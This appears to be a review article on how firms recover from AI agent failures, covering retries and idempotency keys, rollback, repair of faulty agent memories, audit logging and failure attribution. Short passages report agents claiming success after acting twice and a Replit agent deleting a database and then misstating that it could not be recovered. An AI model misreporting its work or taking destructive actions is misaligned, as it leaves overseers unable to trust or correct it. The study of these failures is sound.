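The third method kept a local journal of the agent's requests. It recovered 43.89% of runs, hardly more than naive retry, because the journal did not show what the service had done.

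UndoBench's main study tests whether an agent can avoid doing a task twice. The task was always worth doing, so despite its name, the study doesn't test whether an agent can undo a completed mistake. In the case of the retailer's 15 wrong refunds, idempotency keys would have ensured that each was paid only once, but would not have prevented or reversed them.

### Other models and other moments of failure

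Sah and colleagues later repeated the study with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models completed 79.20% of normal runs, but with naive retry they recovered from 21.48% of lost acknowledgements and caused duplicates in 58.44% of trials. With keys, they recovered from 33.20%, but the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

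The next test changed the services instead of the models. When all 12 recognised keys, recovery rose to 97.24% and the duplicates disappeared. The 21 remaining failures came from empty or invalid model output, which a key can't fix.

Another set of tests moved the fault to different points in the task. Four workflows could be interrupted before a change, partway through it, or after it but before the confirmation. The researchers also added a fourth method, which checked the outside system before retrying. These are the recovery rates for the two commercial models on those four workflows:

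| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Check before retrying | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

Retrying is harmless if a request is interrupted before it changes anything. An interruption partway through the change leaves the system in a state that neither retrying nor cancelling the whole request was designed to handle. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command left behind a lock file that blocked later commands. In the storage workflow, the check couldn't detect the partly uploaded file. Checking first worked only in the cloud workflow, where the agent could see that the new service was already running and move on to directing traffic to it.

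A service can be designed to handle an interrupted change. In Li's tests with keys everywhere, when the agent repeated a request with the same key, the interrupted batch resumed where it had stopped. Duplicates in such batches fell from 25% to zero. Both sets of tests used simulated services, and real payment providers may have more varied delays and errors.

### Sending a run back to an earlier step

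Some failures come from the agent's reasoning rather than the network. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes software that recalculates the agent's stated total from the figures the agent looked up and checks whether the agent made every required lookup. In 120 runs, the software flagged 55 that were wrong and none that were correct. It then returned each flagged run to its last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue.

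Retrying from that point, called resampling, recovered 16% of the failures. Telling the agent which check had failed raised recovery to 45%. Both methods went back to the same step, so the improvement came from the hint, not the rollback. Giving the agent the detailed finding, which often included the correct total, recovered only 36%. With the shorter hint, overall task success rose from 52% to 73%.

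This kind of repair works only if the agent can get better results the second time. In a smaller test, a retry fixed four of five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal. It didn't fix runs in which a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result.

Going back to an earlier point is also safe only before the run has had external effects. The tests used mock tools and research tasks, and the software intervened before the agent delivered its answer. Going back restores the conversation the model reads but nothing outside it. If a refund agent had paid $80 after the restart point, it would have no record of the payment and could pay again, much as LangGraph can repeat an action when it restarts a paused step.

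Idempotency keys only partly solve this problem. If the second attempt issues a $60 refund with the same key, a provider with Stripe's rule rejects it, and the wrong $80 payment stands. If the software creates a new key, the customer gets both refunds, $140 in total. Ding and colleagues note in their survey that restoring an earlier state can also revive a permission that should have lapsed. One remedy they describe is to keep a separate record of irreversible effects and check it before deciding whether to replay the run or take a different path.

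### Undo in a system built for it

Agents can reverse real changes more reliably when the system they work on keeps its earlier states. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair. If the repair makes things worse, a fourth undoes it.

The system saves the current state, runs up to 20 commands and compares a severity score from before and after:

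μ = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights *w* reflect how serious each problem is. If the score has not risen, the change stays. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one example, a repair installs a faulty version of a program and raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

The system with GPT-4o solved two of 13 repair problems when it had only one attempt, three when it could retry but not undo, and nine when it could do both. Retrying helped little without undo because each failed repair left the service harder to fix.

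On another benchmark, it solved nine of 18 problems, but this probably overstates its ability. In eight problems, restarting the affected components removed the fault that the testers had introduced, and a restart might not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting. *SREGym* (2026) tested the system on different problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the system repaired up to 78.5% of the faults.

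These results depend on the strong assumptions that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo restores the saved state exactly. The software refuses any command it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes make undoing changes easier because they store a description of the intended setup and continually adjust the system to match it. Restoring the old description restores much of the old system.

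Payment providers and customers' inboxes have no equivalent of this undo. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interactions with outside systems may need more elaborate compensating actions. The undo also can't help customers who use the service while a bad repair is in place, even if the score later returns to 15.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, found that most evidence for practices such as rolling back an agent's actions comes from code repositories and test systems. Apart from studies of agents that run cloud systems, it found only one study of agent applications in production.

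### Compensations written by a model

When an agent can't restore the exact earlier state, it has to compensate. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga to teams of agents. A language model, rather than a programmer, writes the compensation for each step, and a separate agent checks it. The system also records the dependencies between steps, so if a flight falls through, it can cancel the hotel and train bookings that depended on that flight.

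Chang and Geng report that their system followed a plan's constraints and adapted to disruptions better than language models working alone. The tests included planning a Thanksgiving dinner and coordinating travel to a wedding. They are better evidence that the system can revise a plan than that a hotel would accept a cancellation. The design assumes that each step has a workable compensation and that the outside company will carry it out.

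Kang and colleagues tested a simplified adaptation on simulated customer service tasks. Average scores were higher with it than with no safeguard for four of six models on airline tasks, but lower for five of six on retail tasks. The adaptation was not a validated copy of the original, and the scores measured task completion rather than successful reversals. Ding and colleagues likewise found that papers on agents with lasting state describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how often recovery succeeds or how long it takes.

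## Tests of removing faulty memories from an agent

When the retailer rolled back its refund agent, one false note stayed in the agent's memory. Suppose the return policy allows 30 days, but the note lists it as 60. The restored version uses the same memory store, so it can act on the note and write new memories based on it.

### Where agents keep what they learn

Ding and colleagues' survey of agents with lasting state cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without anyone asking.

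Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) describe in *Forget the Lineage* how an agent usually builds up memories. When new messages arrive, the software searches for related memories, and the model reads both before writing new facts or summaries. Later searches retrieve these, so the agent is soon writing memories based on earlier ones. In one of their tests, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation.

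| Store | What it holds | What the false note could become |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Short statements about customers, orders and rules | "Customers have 60 days to return goods" |
| Summaries | Condensed versions of conversations or cases | A case summary that treats a 45-day-old order as eligible |
| Reusable procedures | Steps the agent saved after finishing a task | "For late returns, check that the order is under 60 days old, then refund" |
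| Shared knowledge base | Articles that agents and staff read and edit | A help article with the 60-day limit |
| Caches | Stored results, kept to save time | A ready-made reply quoting 60 days |
| Search indexes | Numerical versions of texts, used to find related ones | An entry from which someone could recover much of the deleted text |

A version rollback leaves all of these stores unchanged. Some agents also retrain part of the model on past work, and *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) counts skills learned this way as memory.

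Suppose that on Monday, after the rollback, a customer asks to return a 45-day-old order. The restored agent finds the note, pays the refund and saves a summary of the case. That night it turns the day's cases into a procedure for late returns. On Wednesday an employee copies the procedure into a help article. By the time someone notices the mistake on Friday, the wrong limit is in the note, the summary, the procedure and the article, and only the note was written before the rollback.

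### How agents act on an outdated policy

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether agents follow a policy that their memory system has already marked as revoked. In the main experiment, they loaded memory systems with an old policy and its replacement, then asked agents an ordinary question on the subject. Two of the five systems they studied returned the old policy, one of them only after the researchers turned off a default filter. Both ranked it above the new policy every time. In 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%), the agents, built on nine models, took the harmful action that the old policy allowed.

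Withholding revoked records at retrieval reduced this rate to zero. Telling the model to disregard outdated policies reduced it only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text did not show which policy was outdated. Choosing a stronger model did not reliably help either. Rates ranged from 15.0% to 60.0% across models, and the lowest and highest both came from cheaper models.

The filter works only if the old record is marked as revoked. When the researchers supplied plain text explaining that the policy had changed, three of the five systems stored both policies and did not mark the old one as revoked in any of the nine scenarios. The other two marked it in four and six scenarios. Telling the retailer's agent that the limit is really 30 days may therefore just add a second, conflicting note.

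Guessing which of two conflicting notes is newer can make an agent more likely to take harmful actions. An early version of Shen and colleagues' filter broke ties by search ranking. On a system without dates or status marks, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. The corrected version keeps both and reports the conflict.

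### Deleting the note

Deletion is the easiest remedy, and it would have been enough if the retailer had found the note before the agent used it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion after the agent had already written a summary. The test used invented secrets instead of false policies, but leftover copies cause the same problem in both cases. After the original record was deleted, a single question still recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. Agents that had not been given the secret never produced it.

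The summaries in this test copied their sources word for word, which made a leak likely. In another test, only the secret's separate parts and a public rule for combining them remained, but three models still reconstructed the secret in 62–99% of cases. Removing every summary traced to the deleted record, and rebuilding those summaries from the remaining records where possible, stopped the leaks in the settings tested.

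Searching for leftover copies by their wording finds only some of them. *MemCut* (2026) compared how recoverable different types of fact were after a cleanup, and found that facts that depend on a chain of related records were the most recoverable in 12 of 16 configurations. Those records name the right people and firms but don't share the wording of the deletion request. In the retailer's case, a search for "60 days" would miss a summary recording only that a March order still qualified in May.

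The memory software may also keep the text of a deleted memory. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source memory tool, and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a history table. That is useful to someone investigating the fault, but it means that deleting a memory does not erase its text.

### Restoring a snapshot

The retailer could instead restore the whole memory to its state just before the false note was added. This would remove the note and everything the agent derived from it in the same store, without anyone having to trace those entries. Some memory systems make this easy by keeping every revision and moving a tag to mark the active one, much as platforms move a label between agent versions. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, Kumiho.

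But if the agent saves 40 notes a day and someone finds the false one after five days, restoring a snapshot from before the error deletes about 200 of the retailer's notes to remove a handful. Other agents that share the store lose their notes too. A snapshot can also bring back personal information that a customer has since asked the firm to delete. Ding and colleagues describe a similar conflict in memory systems that never erase anything, which are excellent for audits but cannot fulfil a deletion request.

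Restoring a snapshot makes the most sense when someone finds the fault within minutes, or when the faulty version has written so many bad notes that separating out the good ones would take longer than relearning them.

### Tracing everything derived from the note

A third remedy removes the false note and repairs what depends on it, while leaving other memories alone. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls its version dependency-guided rollback repair. The method starts from a failed task and a list *F* of memories that someone has already identified as faulty.

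1. The software builds a graph of the agent's work. Its nodes are the user's requests, the memories and the agent's steps, such as reading a memory, making a claim, calling a tool or giving an answer. An arrow runs from each source to whatever relied on it. Coming later in time is not enough for an arrow in this trace.
2. It finds the step that created each faulty memory and follows the arrows forward. Everything it reaches forms the set *A*₀ of possibly affected items.
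3. It looks for independent support. A claim, plan or answer *v* in *A*₀ stays if it has at least one source *p* that lies outside both *F* and *A*₀. The user's request doesn't count, because it prompts a step without confirming it.
4. It deletes the faulty memories and marks unsupported steps as invalid. It quarantines an unsupported derived memory, meaning that auditors can still see it but the agent can't, if the memory contains a detail found only in the fault, such as a wrong number or date.
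5. It reruns the invalid steps that the final answer depended on, in their original order and with the repaired memory, and then writes a new answer.

One of the test cases closely resembles the retailer's problem. A customer support agent had correctly recorded a 30-day refund window, but a later update to its summary changed this to 45 days. The trace reached 21 items. The software deleted the bad summary and reran the update, which produced a summary with the 30-day window. It kept four other derived memories that had independent support. Clearing the agent's entire memory would also have removed the false number, but the agent would have lost the history it needed to answer the question.

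The independent-support rule in step 3 is lenient because it keeps an item if one sound source supports any part of it. For example, the retailer's case summary might take the order date from the order system and the refund limit from the false note. The order system would count as independent support, so the summary could be kept with the wrong limit in it.

### The 150-case test

Wang and colleagues planted faulty memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer support tasks. These memories had corrupted values, were outdated, belonged to another user, or were summaries that no longer matched their sources. All the methods in the table used GPT-4o and received the same list of faulty memories. In "model-judged repair", a language model reads the failed run and decides what to delete and rerun.

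A task counted as recovered if the new answer had all the required facts and none of the false ones. The researchers then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request. Recurrence is the share of recovered tasks that failed on this repeat. The last column combines the recovery and recurrence rates and is approximate.

| Method | Recovered | Recurrence | Sound memories kept | Model calls per task | Right both times |
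|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Delete the memories used in affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 | 19% |
| Model-judged repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 | 63% |
| Dependency-guided repair, rerunning nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 | 78% |

Dependency-guided repair corrected more answers than the strongest competing method and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But its repairs were less likely to last, and it fell slightly behind once recurrence was included. The method reruns only what the current answer depends on. This saves model calls, but errors can recur because stored information that matters to the next request can stay wrong or missing. Rerunning nearly every step cut recurrence to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls.

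For the retailer, 18 extra model calls probably cost far less than one wrong $80 refund, so the thorough version looks like the better choice, unless a rerun step could pay a refund again. Wang and colleagues require any tool with external effects to be resettable, safe to repeat, or able to compensate for its earlier effects.

Most recurring faults came from outdated memories. Dependency-guided repair recovered 94.1% of the tasks with outdated memories, but the fault returned in 78.1% of the recovered ones. Faults from corrupted values never returned. The difference in recurrence between dependency-guided and model-judged repair also depended on the model. Recurrence was 9.1% with dependency-guided repair and 10.8% with model-judged repair for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 6.1% and 19.6% for Qwen3.6-27B, though recovery rates were lower for both methods. Each figure comes from a single run.

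The test provides little evidence about step 4, the quarantine. The software considered 143 derived memories, of which 141 passed the support check, and it quarantined none. The memory repair that the test measured was mainly deleting the faults the researchers had pointed out and rerunning the steps that had produced them.

### Withdraw, rebuild, republish

Zhao and colleagues start from the bad source instead of a failed answer, and try to repair everything derived from it, whoever uses it next. Their system, MemoRepair, works in this order:

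1. It withdraws the source and all its descendants at once, so that no agent can use them during the repair.
2. It decides how to replace each descendant. It can recompute a cached result, rewrite a summary or procedure, or retrain a learned skill. If too little sound material remains, it removes the item for good.
3. It chooses which replacements are worth making.
4. It tests each replacement and republishes only those that pass. Anything that depends on a failed replacement stays withdrawn.

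For the third step, let *w*ᵢ be the value of replacing item *i*, *c*ᵢ the cost, and λ the weight given to cost. The system sets *x*ᵢ to 1 for items it will replace and 0 for the others, and maximises

Σ (*w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ, with *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*ⱼ whenever item *i* needs item *j* first.

Suppose λ is 0.3, as in the main experiments. The retailer's case summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, so it scores −0.2 and isn't worth rewriting on its own. The procedure for late returns has a value of 3 and a cost of 2, so it scores 2.4. Because the procedure draws on the summary, the system rewrites both, for a total score of 2.2.

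On two collections of agent tasks, six existing memory systems left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items available to agents, while MemoRepair left none. MemoRepair's result follows from its design, since it first withdraws every item that the records link to the source, and the tests gave it complete records.

Getting good replacements back into service was much harder. MemoRepair republished only 5.1–45.1% of the items it classed as repairable. That was still 91.1–94.3% of what trying every possible repair would have achieved, using 57–76% of the resources. An agent repaired this way is safer but knows less, at least until it relearns what it lost.

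MemoRepair republished far more repairable items when the faulty source was corrected than when it was deleted. In the collection of tool-using tasks, it republished 45.1% after a correction and 22.4% after a deletion. In the other collection, the figures were 33.1% and 5.1%. A rewritten summary needs accurate information to draw on, so the retailer should replace the false note with the 30-day policy rather than just erase it.

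The tests in step 4 also have to be thorough. Checking only the format let through 88.6% of bad replacements, and checking only that the replacement worked on a task let through 29.8%. The full set of checks caught them all, but a replacement can pass every check and still be wrong in a situation nobody tested.

### Whether agents use the corrected information

Correct information in memory helps only if the agent uses it. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) tested this with hospital records, replacing one medication order with one of double the strength. Two small models then listed each patient's medications. In some runs they worked from a memory that the software had rebuilt or repaired, and in others they reread the current records.

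Both models gave the new strength for all 13 patients when they reread the records, but for eight or nine when they used rebuilt or repaired memory. In all 18 of these failures, the text the model received contained the new value, so the repair had worked and the model had left the value out. In 16 of the 18, the model had omitted the same medication before the change, which suggests a general weakness in using stored facts more than a problem with the repair. When the software didn't update the derived memories, neither model ever gave the new strength.

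The models also left out other medications more often when rereading, and the difference was small on a combined measure of adopting the change and keeping everything else. Chu repeated the comparison on other patients and found no statistically significant advantage for rereading in any of the four main tests. The models had only 7 billion parameters, so today's leading models may leave out fewer medications.

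Rereading short records used fewer tokens than relying on repaired memory. With new patients, repaired memory used 3.5–4.3 times as many tokens as rereading over the whole process, even though repairing memory used far fewer than rebuilding it. On records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens overall than rereading everything after 2–14 uses, partly because the software had cut some extracted facts short. Rereading only the relevant documents used the fewest tokens at every record length.

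A refund policy is short and has an official text. The retailer could have its agent read that text before each refund and bar the agent from saving policies as memories. The agent could still remember facts recorded nowhere else, such as a customer's preferred delivery time.

### What a repair needs beforehand

All three remedies depend on someone noticing that a memory is wrong. Even a snapshot has to predate the fault, so the retailer needs to know when the agent saved the note. Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues gave their software the faulty items at the start, and their results would be worse if a detector had to find those items.

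Tracing also needs provenance, a record of which sources the agent used for each memory. The agent's software has to save this record when it creates the memory. Even a few missing links can leave many affected items in use, because each missing link hides everything beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. When they removed 5%, 61.8% did.

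In Wang and colleagues' system, the model itself lists the sources it relied on, and it may forget one. Ameur and colleagues avoid this by counting everything the model saw as a source. That catches every possible influence within the system but condemns many innocent memories. If a memory draws on *f* conversation turns, and the firm has to remove a random share *p* of all turns, the memory survives with a probability of about

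(1 − *p*)^*f*.

When *p* is 1%, a memory written from four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, and one written from 100 turns has a 37% chance. In the paper's largest test, removing 1% of turns erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it wrote from four turns at a time. The model also gave better answers with the shorter notes. A firm can therefore make later repairs easier by having its agent write short notes from few sources.

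Ding and colleagues read the public documentation of several AI assistants and found that users can often view, edit or delete memories. The products rarely show which other memories came from a given one, or help users reverse an outside action that a memory influenced.

Ding and colleagues found only 27 works on rollback, compared with 269 on retrieving memories and 66 on forgetting. The 27 cover reverting stored information, compensating for half-finished tasks, and undoing effects outside the system. According to their survey, the count is almost certainly too high for the last of these, which is the hardest. All 27 date from 2025 or later. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on recovery and governance, so the shortage is unlikely to come from neglecting those topics, although they don't claim to have found everything.

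### Copies outside the agent's memory

None of these methods can fix the help article that the employee wrote on Wednesday. Because a person copied the note into the article, the agent's records don't link the two. Restoring the agent's memory leaves the article in place, and the agent can relearn the 60-day limit the next time it reads the knowledge base.

Such a copy can keep the original error from being repaired. If the agent cites the article in a later case, dependency-guided repair counts the article as independent support and keeps the wrong conclusion. Two agents that share a memory store can mislead staff in a similar way, because their agreement looks like confirmation. Shen and colleagues point out that a second query to the same store is not an independent check.

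Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stops a deleted item from re-entering memory. The filter matches only exact text, so one that blocks "60 days" would let "two months" through. The retailer would do better to check any new memory about refunds against the official policy, however the memory is worded.

Someone also has to look for copies by hand. The retailer can search its help articles, reply templates and staff guides for the wrong limit, in any wording, and ask employees whether they have used it. It should correct the article with a dated explanation, since staff who remember the 60-day limit may otherwise think the correction is a mistake. If a supplier's agent has received the procedure, the retailer can only ask the supplier to remove it. Ameur and colleagues designed encryption that makes a deleted memory and all its recorded descendants unreadable, even in old backups, but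 they acknowledge that no storage system can retrieve what someone copied out before the deletion.

Repairing memory doesn't recover Monday's refund either. Wang and colleagues' method applies only to the agent's own records and corrects only the last answer in a session. The graph shows which refunds and replies relied on the false note. Staff can use it to decide which customers to contact, then search separately for refunds that employees approved after reading the help article.

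## Logs as evidence of what an agent did

The retailer can trace its false note through the agent's memory, but the refunds, emails and record edits are in other systems, some of which belong to other firms. After a fault, investigators need an action trail, a linked record of what the agent read, decided and changed during each contact, which customer it was acting for, which version was running and who had authorized it. They also need the trail to find out who has since relied on the changes.

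Without a log of an agent's steps, even its developers may be unable to explain a fault. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Anthropic in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*. Anthropic's Research system uses several sub-agents to search for information, and users complained that it missed facts that were easy to find. The team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor queries, poor sources or broken tools until it began recording the steps of live runs.

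### What to record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit, the span, records one operation, such as a model call, and a trace links the spans from one job. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for agent runs, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines them for tool calls, but together they cover only part of what the retailer needs.

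| Question | What the trail should contain | OpenTelemetry's fields for agents and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Which version ran? | Run and version identifiers, model, prompt, tools, permissions | Agent version, if the application supplies it, and the model that answered |
| For whom? | Conversation, customer and order | Conversation |
| On whose authority? | Agent identity, the person or agent that delegated the task, any approval | Agent identity, but no approval |
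| What did it read? | Each document and memory entry, with its version | The data source as a whole; full messages if the firm opts in |
| What did it change? | Tool arguments and results, old and new values, the receiving system's identifier | Tool call identifier; arguments and results if the firm opts in |
| Who relied on it? | Later runs and decisions that used the changed record | None |

OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts, messages and outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. With the default settings, the retailer could see that the agent had called the refund tool at 10:42, but not the order, the amount or the refund number that the payment provider returned.

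The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Field names may still change, so a firm that adopts the conventions now should expect some rework.

### One identifier across several logs

The agent's log records what the agent requested, and the receiving system's records show what took effect. Matching the two requires an identifier that appears in both. The idempotency key that prevents a duplicate refund can also serve as this identifier. In this invented example, the retailer's software attaches the key to the payment, the email and the record edit.

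| Log | Entry | Shared identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Run 8841, version 12, refund tool called for $80 | order-5517-refund-1 |
| Payment provider | Refund 302, $80 paid at 10:42 | order-5517-refund-1 |
| Email service | Message 77120 delivered at 10:43 | order-5517-refund-1 |
| Order database | Order 5517 changed from "delivered" to "refunded" | order-5517-refund-1 |

An investigator can start from any row and find the others. Matching entries by time and amount is much less dependable. At 500 contacts an hour, the retailer handles about eight a minute, and two of them could easily involve an $80 refund.

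The retailer can find requests that never took effect by looking up each of the agent's refunds in the provider's records, and payments missing from the agent's log by looking up each of the provider's refunds there. A payment may be missing because a tool crashed before writing its entry. A memory note has no payment attached, so the retailer has to link it through the run identifier.

### Reconstructing the retailer's incident

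With these links, the retailer can work outwards from the faulty version. The intermediate figures here are invented too.

1. **Select the contacts.** The retailer handled 3,000 contacts in the six hours, and the version field picks out the 300 that went to the new version. If the old version wrongly grants refunds in 1% of contacts, it made about 27 wrong refunds in the same period. Without the version field, investigators would have 42 wrong refunds and no way to tell which came from the new version.
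2. **Find the payments.** The provider's records show that 75 of the 300 customers received a refund.
3. **Check them against the policy.** Software compares order dates and amounts with the rules and finds 12 wrong refunds. Employees read the other 63 cases and find three more, in which the agent had accepted a damage claim without the required photograph.
4. **Follow the keys.** The 15 refunds lead to 15 emails and 15 record edits. The database's own history shows who has opened or changed those records since.
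5. **List the memories.** Investigators read every note that the 300 runs saved and find the false one.
6. **Search for later use.** By Friday, the agent had retrieved the note, or a memory derived from it, in 120 further contacts.

The contacts in step 6 went to the restored version, so a search limited to the faulty version would have missed them. The wrong time limit made no difference in 96 of these contacts. In ten, the agent refunded an order that was 31 to 60 days old. In the other 14, it told the customer about the 60-day limit but did not issue a refund.

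The blast radius, the full set of people, records and systems affected, therefore depends on what the retailer counts as affected.

| Group | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed: the fault could have influenced the contact | 420 contacts | Version field and memory retrievals |
| Changed: the fault led to a wrong payment or message | 39 contacts, with 25 wrong refunds | Payment, email and order records |
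| Harmed: somebody is worse off | The retailer, by up to $2,000, and any customer who relied on a wrong promise | Accounts, complaints and conversations with customers |

Writing to everyone exposed would send 381 customers a puzzling apology. Contacting only those who received money would miss the 14 who were given the wrong deadline. One of them may have a 28-day-old order and miss the real deadline. The retailer cannot tell from any log whether a customer is relying on the promise, so it has to honour the promise or correct it quickly.

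The figure of 39 may also be too low, since the new version may have wrongly refused some refunds. Investigators should read a sample of the 225 contacts in which it paid nothing.

### Common gaps in the trail

If an agent logs in with an employee's credentials, the order database attributes the agent's edits to the employee. Giving the agent its own identity solves only part of the problem, because the agent may be acting for someone else. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explains that existing authorisation software often keeps only the most recent caller in a chain of delegation. In Tallam's design, the record keeps the whole chain, and an agent has only the powers that everyone above it in the chain also has.

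Suppose a supervisor may refund up to $500, the planning agent up to $100 and the refund agent up to $50. If the refund agent mistakenly refunds $80, that is a failure of permissions, because the payment exceeds its limit. If all three limits had been above $80, the same mistake would have been a failure of judgement, which needs a different remedy. Investigators can't tell which failure occurred from a log that names only the refund agent.

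Records of sub-agents are often hard to connect to the main run. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal from developers of the website management system Drupal, describes software that linked related AI calls only through undocumented prefixes. Each viewing tool had to group the calls using its own method, and one update introduced a prefix that none of the tools could parse. The proposal would use OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier instead.

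Some services keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Keeping a random 10% would lose the traces of 13 or 14 of the retailer's 15 wrong refunds, so the retailer should record every external effect and sample only harmless operations such as lookups. Deleting logs after 30 days would also lose evidence, because an audit in the third month could find a wrong refund but not the version that issued it.

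The retailer also has limited evidence of what happens outside its own systems. The email service can confirm that it delivered a message, but not what the customer did next. If a supplier's agent ordered stock because of a wrong record, the supplier may be the only one who knows. The retailer can ask for such records in its contracts, preferably before it needs them.

### What redaction removes

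*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measured how much it hinders an investigator when a log leaves out content. Zhu and Pu generated 312 runs in which a team of software components had to update one record, such as an order. In 216 runs, one component chose a reference to the wrong record, and a later step acted on it. Five language models then read each log at several levels of detail. They had to judge whether the run had failed and identify the step where the fault began.

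The models detected almost every failure, whether they were given the complete log or only the fields with direct equivalents in OpenTelemetry's generic conventions. They identified the right step in 33.8–97.2% of cases with the complete log, but in at most 0.5% with the reduced one. About 99% of their answers from the reduced log pointed to the incorrect update itself instead of the earlier choice that had caused it. In the retailer's case, this would be like blaming the payment tool for an error caused by a rule in the prompt. A firm that opts into recording content would have a better log than the reduced one.

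Removing only the record of each component's decisions reduced accuracy to zero for all five models. This is partly due to the test's design. Each faulty run had a twin whose fault had a different origin, and the two logs were identical without the decisions, so no model could have been right more than half the time. The other results are more informative. Adding the identity of each component to a small set of decision and source fields raised accuracy from 5.6–61.8% to 86.1–100%. Removing details of tool inputs and later changes left accuracy the same or better for four of the five models. Recording the decision, its sources and the identity of whoever made it therefore matters more to a log's usefulness than the volume of detail.

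Zhu and Pu also tested whether models report when a log is insufficient to identify a fault. When two different faults had produced exactly the same detailed log, Claude Opus 5 still named a single cause in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all cases. Telling the models to rule out alternatives first reduced this error in Claude Opus 5 and the two GPT models, but GPT-5.6 Sol then gave no answer in 34.0% of the cases that did have one, up from 24.3%.

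### The agent's own account

An agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence, because the model composes it from the text in its context and may never have received the outcome of its actions. In Li's tests, agents usually reported success even after acting twice. Agents can also overstate the damage, as when one on the coding platform Replit wrongly told its user that a deleted database could not be recovered.

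After a rollback, the retailer would also be questioning a different version of the agent from the one that made the mistake. The restored version can read the old conversation and suggest a plausible reason for the refund, as an outsider could. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* warns that people can trust a system too much when its explanations don't reflect how it reached its decision.

The agent's explanation is still useful as a lead. If the agent cites a rule that doesn't exist, investigators can search its prompt and memory for that rule. But they should use the payment provider's records to determine whether the money left.

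Logs need protection too, because an agent that can edit its own log can erase evidence by mistake. The retailer can keep the log in a system where the agent can add entries but not change them. Tallam recommends tamper-evident records, which show whether an entry was altered later but not whether it was false from the start.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

After finding a bad run, investigators may want software to identify the step that caused it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two measures. Agent accuracy is how often a method identifies the right agent in a team, and step accuracy is how often it identifies the exact step. Step accuracy is harder to achieve because an agent usually acts several times.

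Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describes a method that needs no language model during the investigation. It builds a graph from the log, linking consecutive actions by the same agent, messages to their recipients, and data to the steps that used it. Starting from the visible error, it goes back through the links to collect possible causes, and gives each step *v* a score:

score(*v*) = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence.

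The position term covers how early the step came and how far it is from the error. The structure term covers the step's links to other steps. The remaining terms use clues such as the word "error", handovers between agents and hedged wording.

On 550 synthetic failures, including 51 in customer service, the method ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. But ranking steps by position alone was right in 87.3% of cases. Wang had planted 60% of the faults at the second or third step, so the test favoured a method that gives most weight to position. Wang argues that early decisions also shape what follows in real systems, and the method did find 92.7% of the late faults. Each run had a single cause and an accurate log, which a firm can't count on.

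Other methods use a language model to read the log. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has the model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them and passes the violations on for a second judgement. This improved step accuracy by an average of 75% over earlier methods. A reviewer can also read the list of violations, which is useful even if the final verdict is wrong.

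*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one case, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings, and answered five instead of six. The web-browsing agent had retrieved the right table, but another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when it compared the lists. The method correctly identified the comparison as the source of the error, rather than the retrieval or the final answer.

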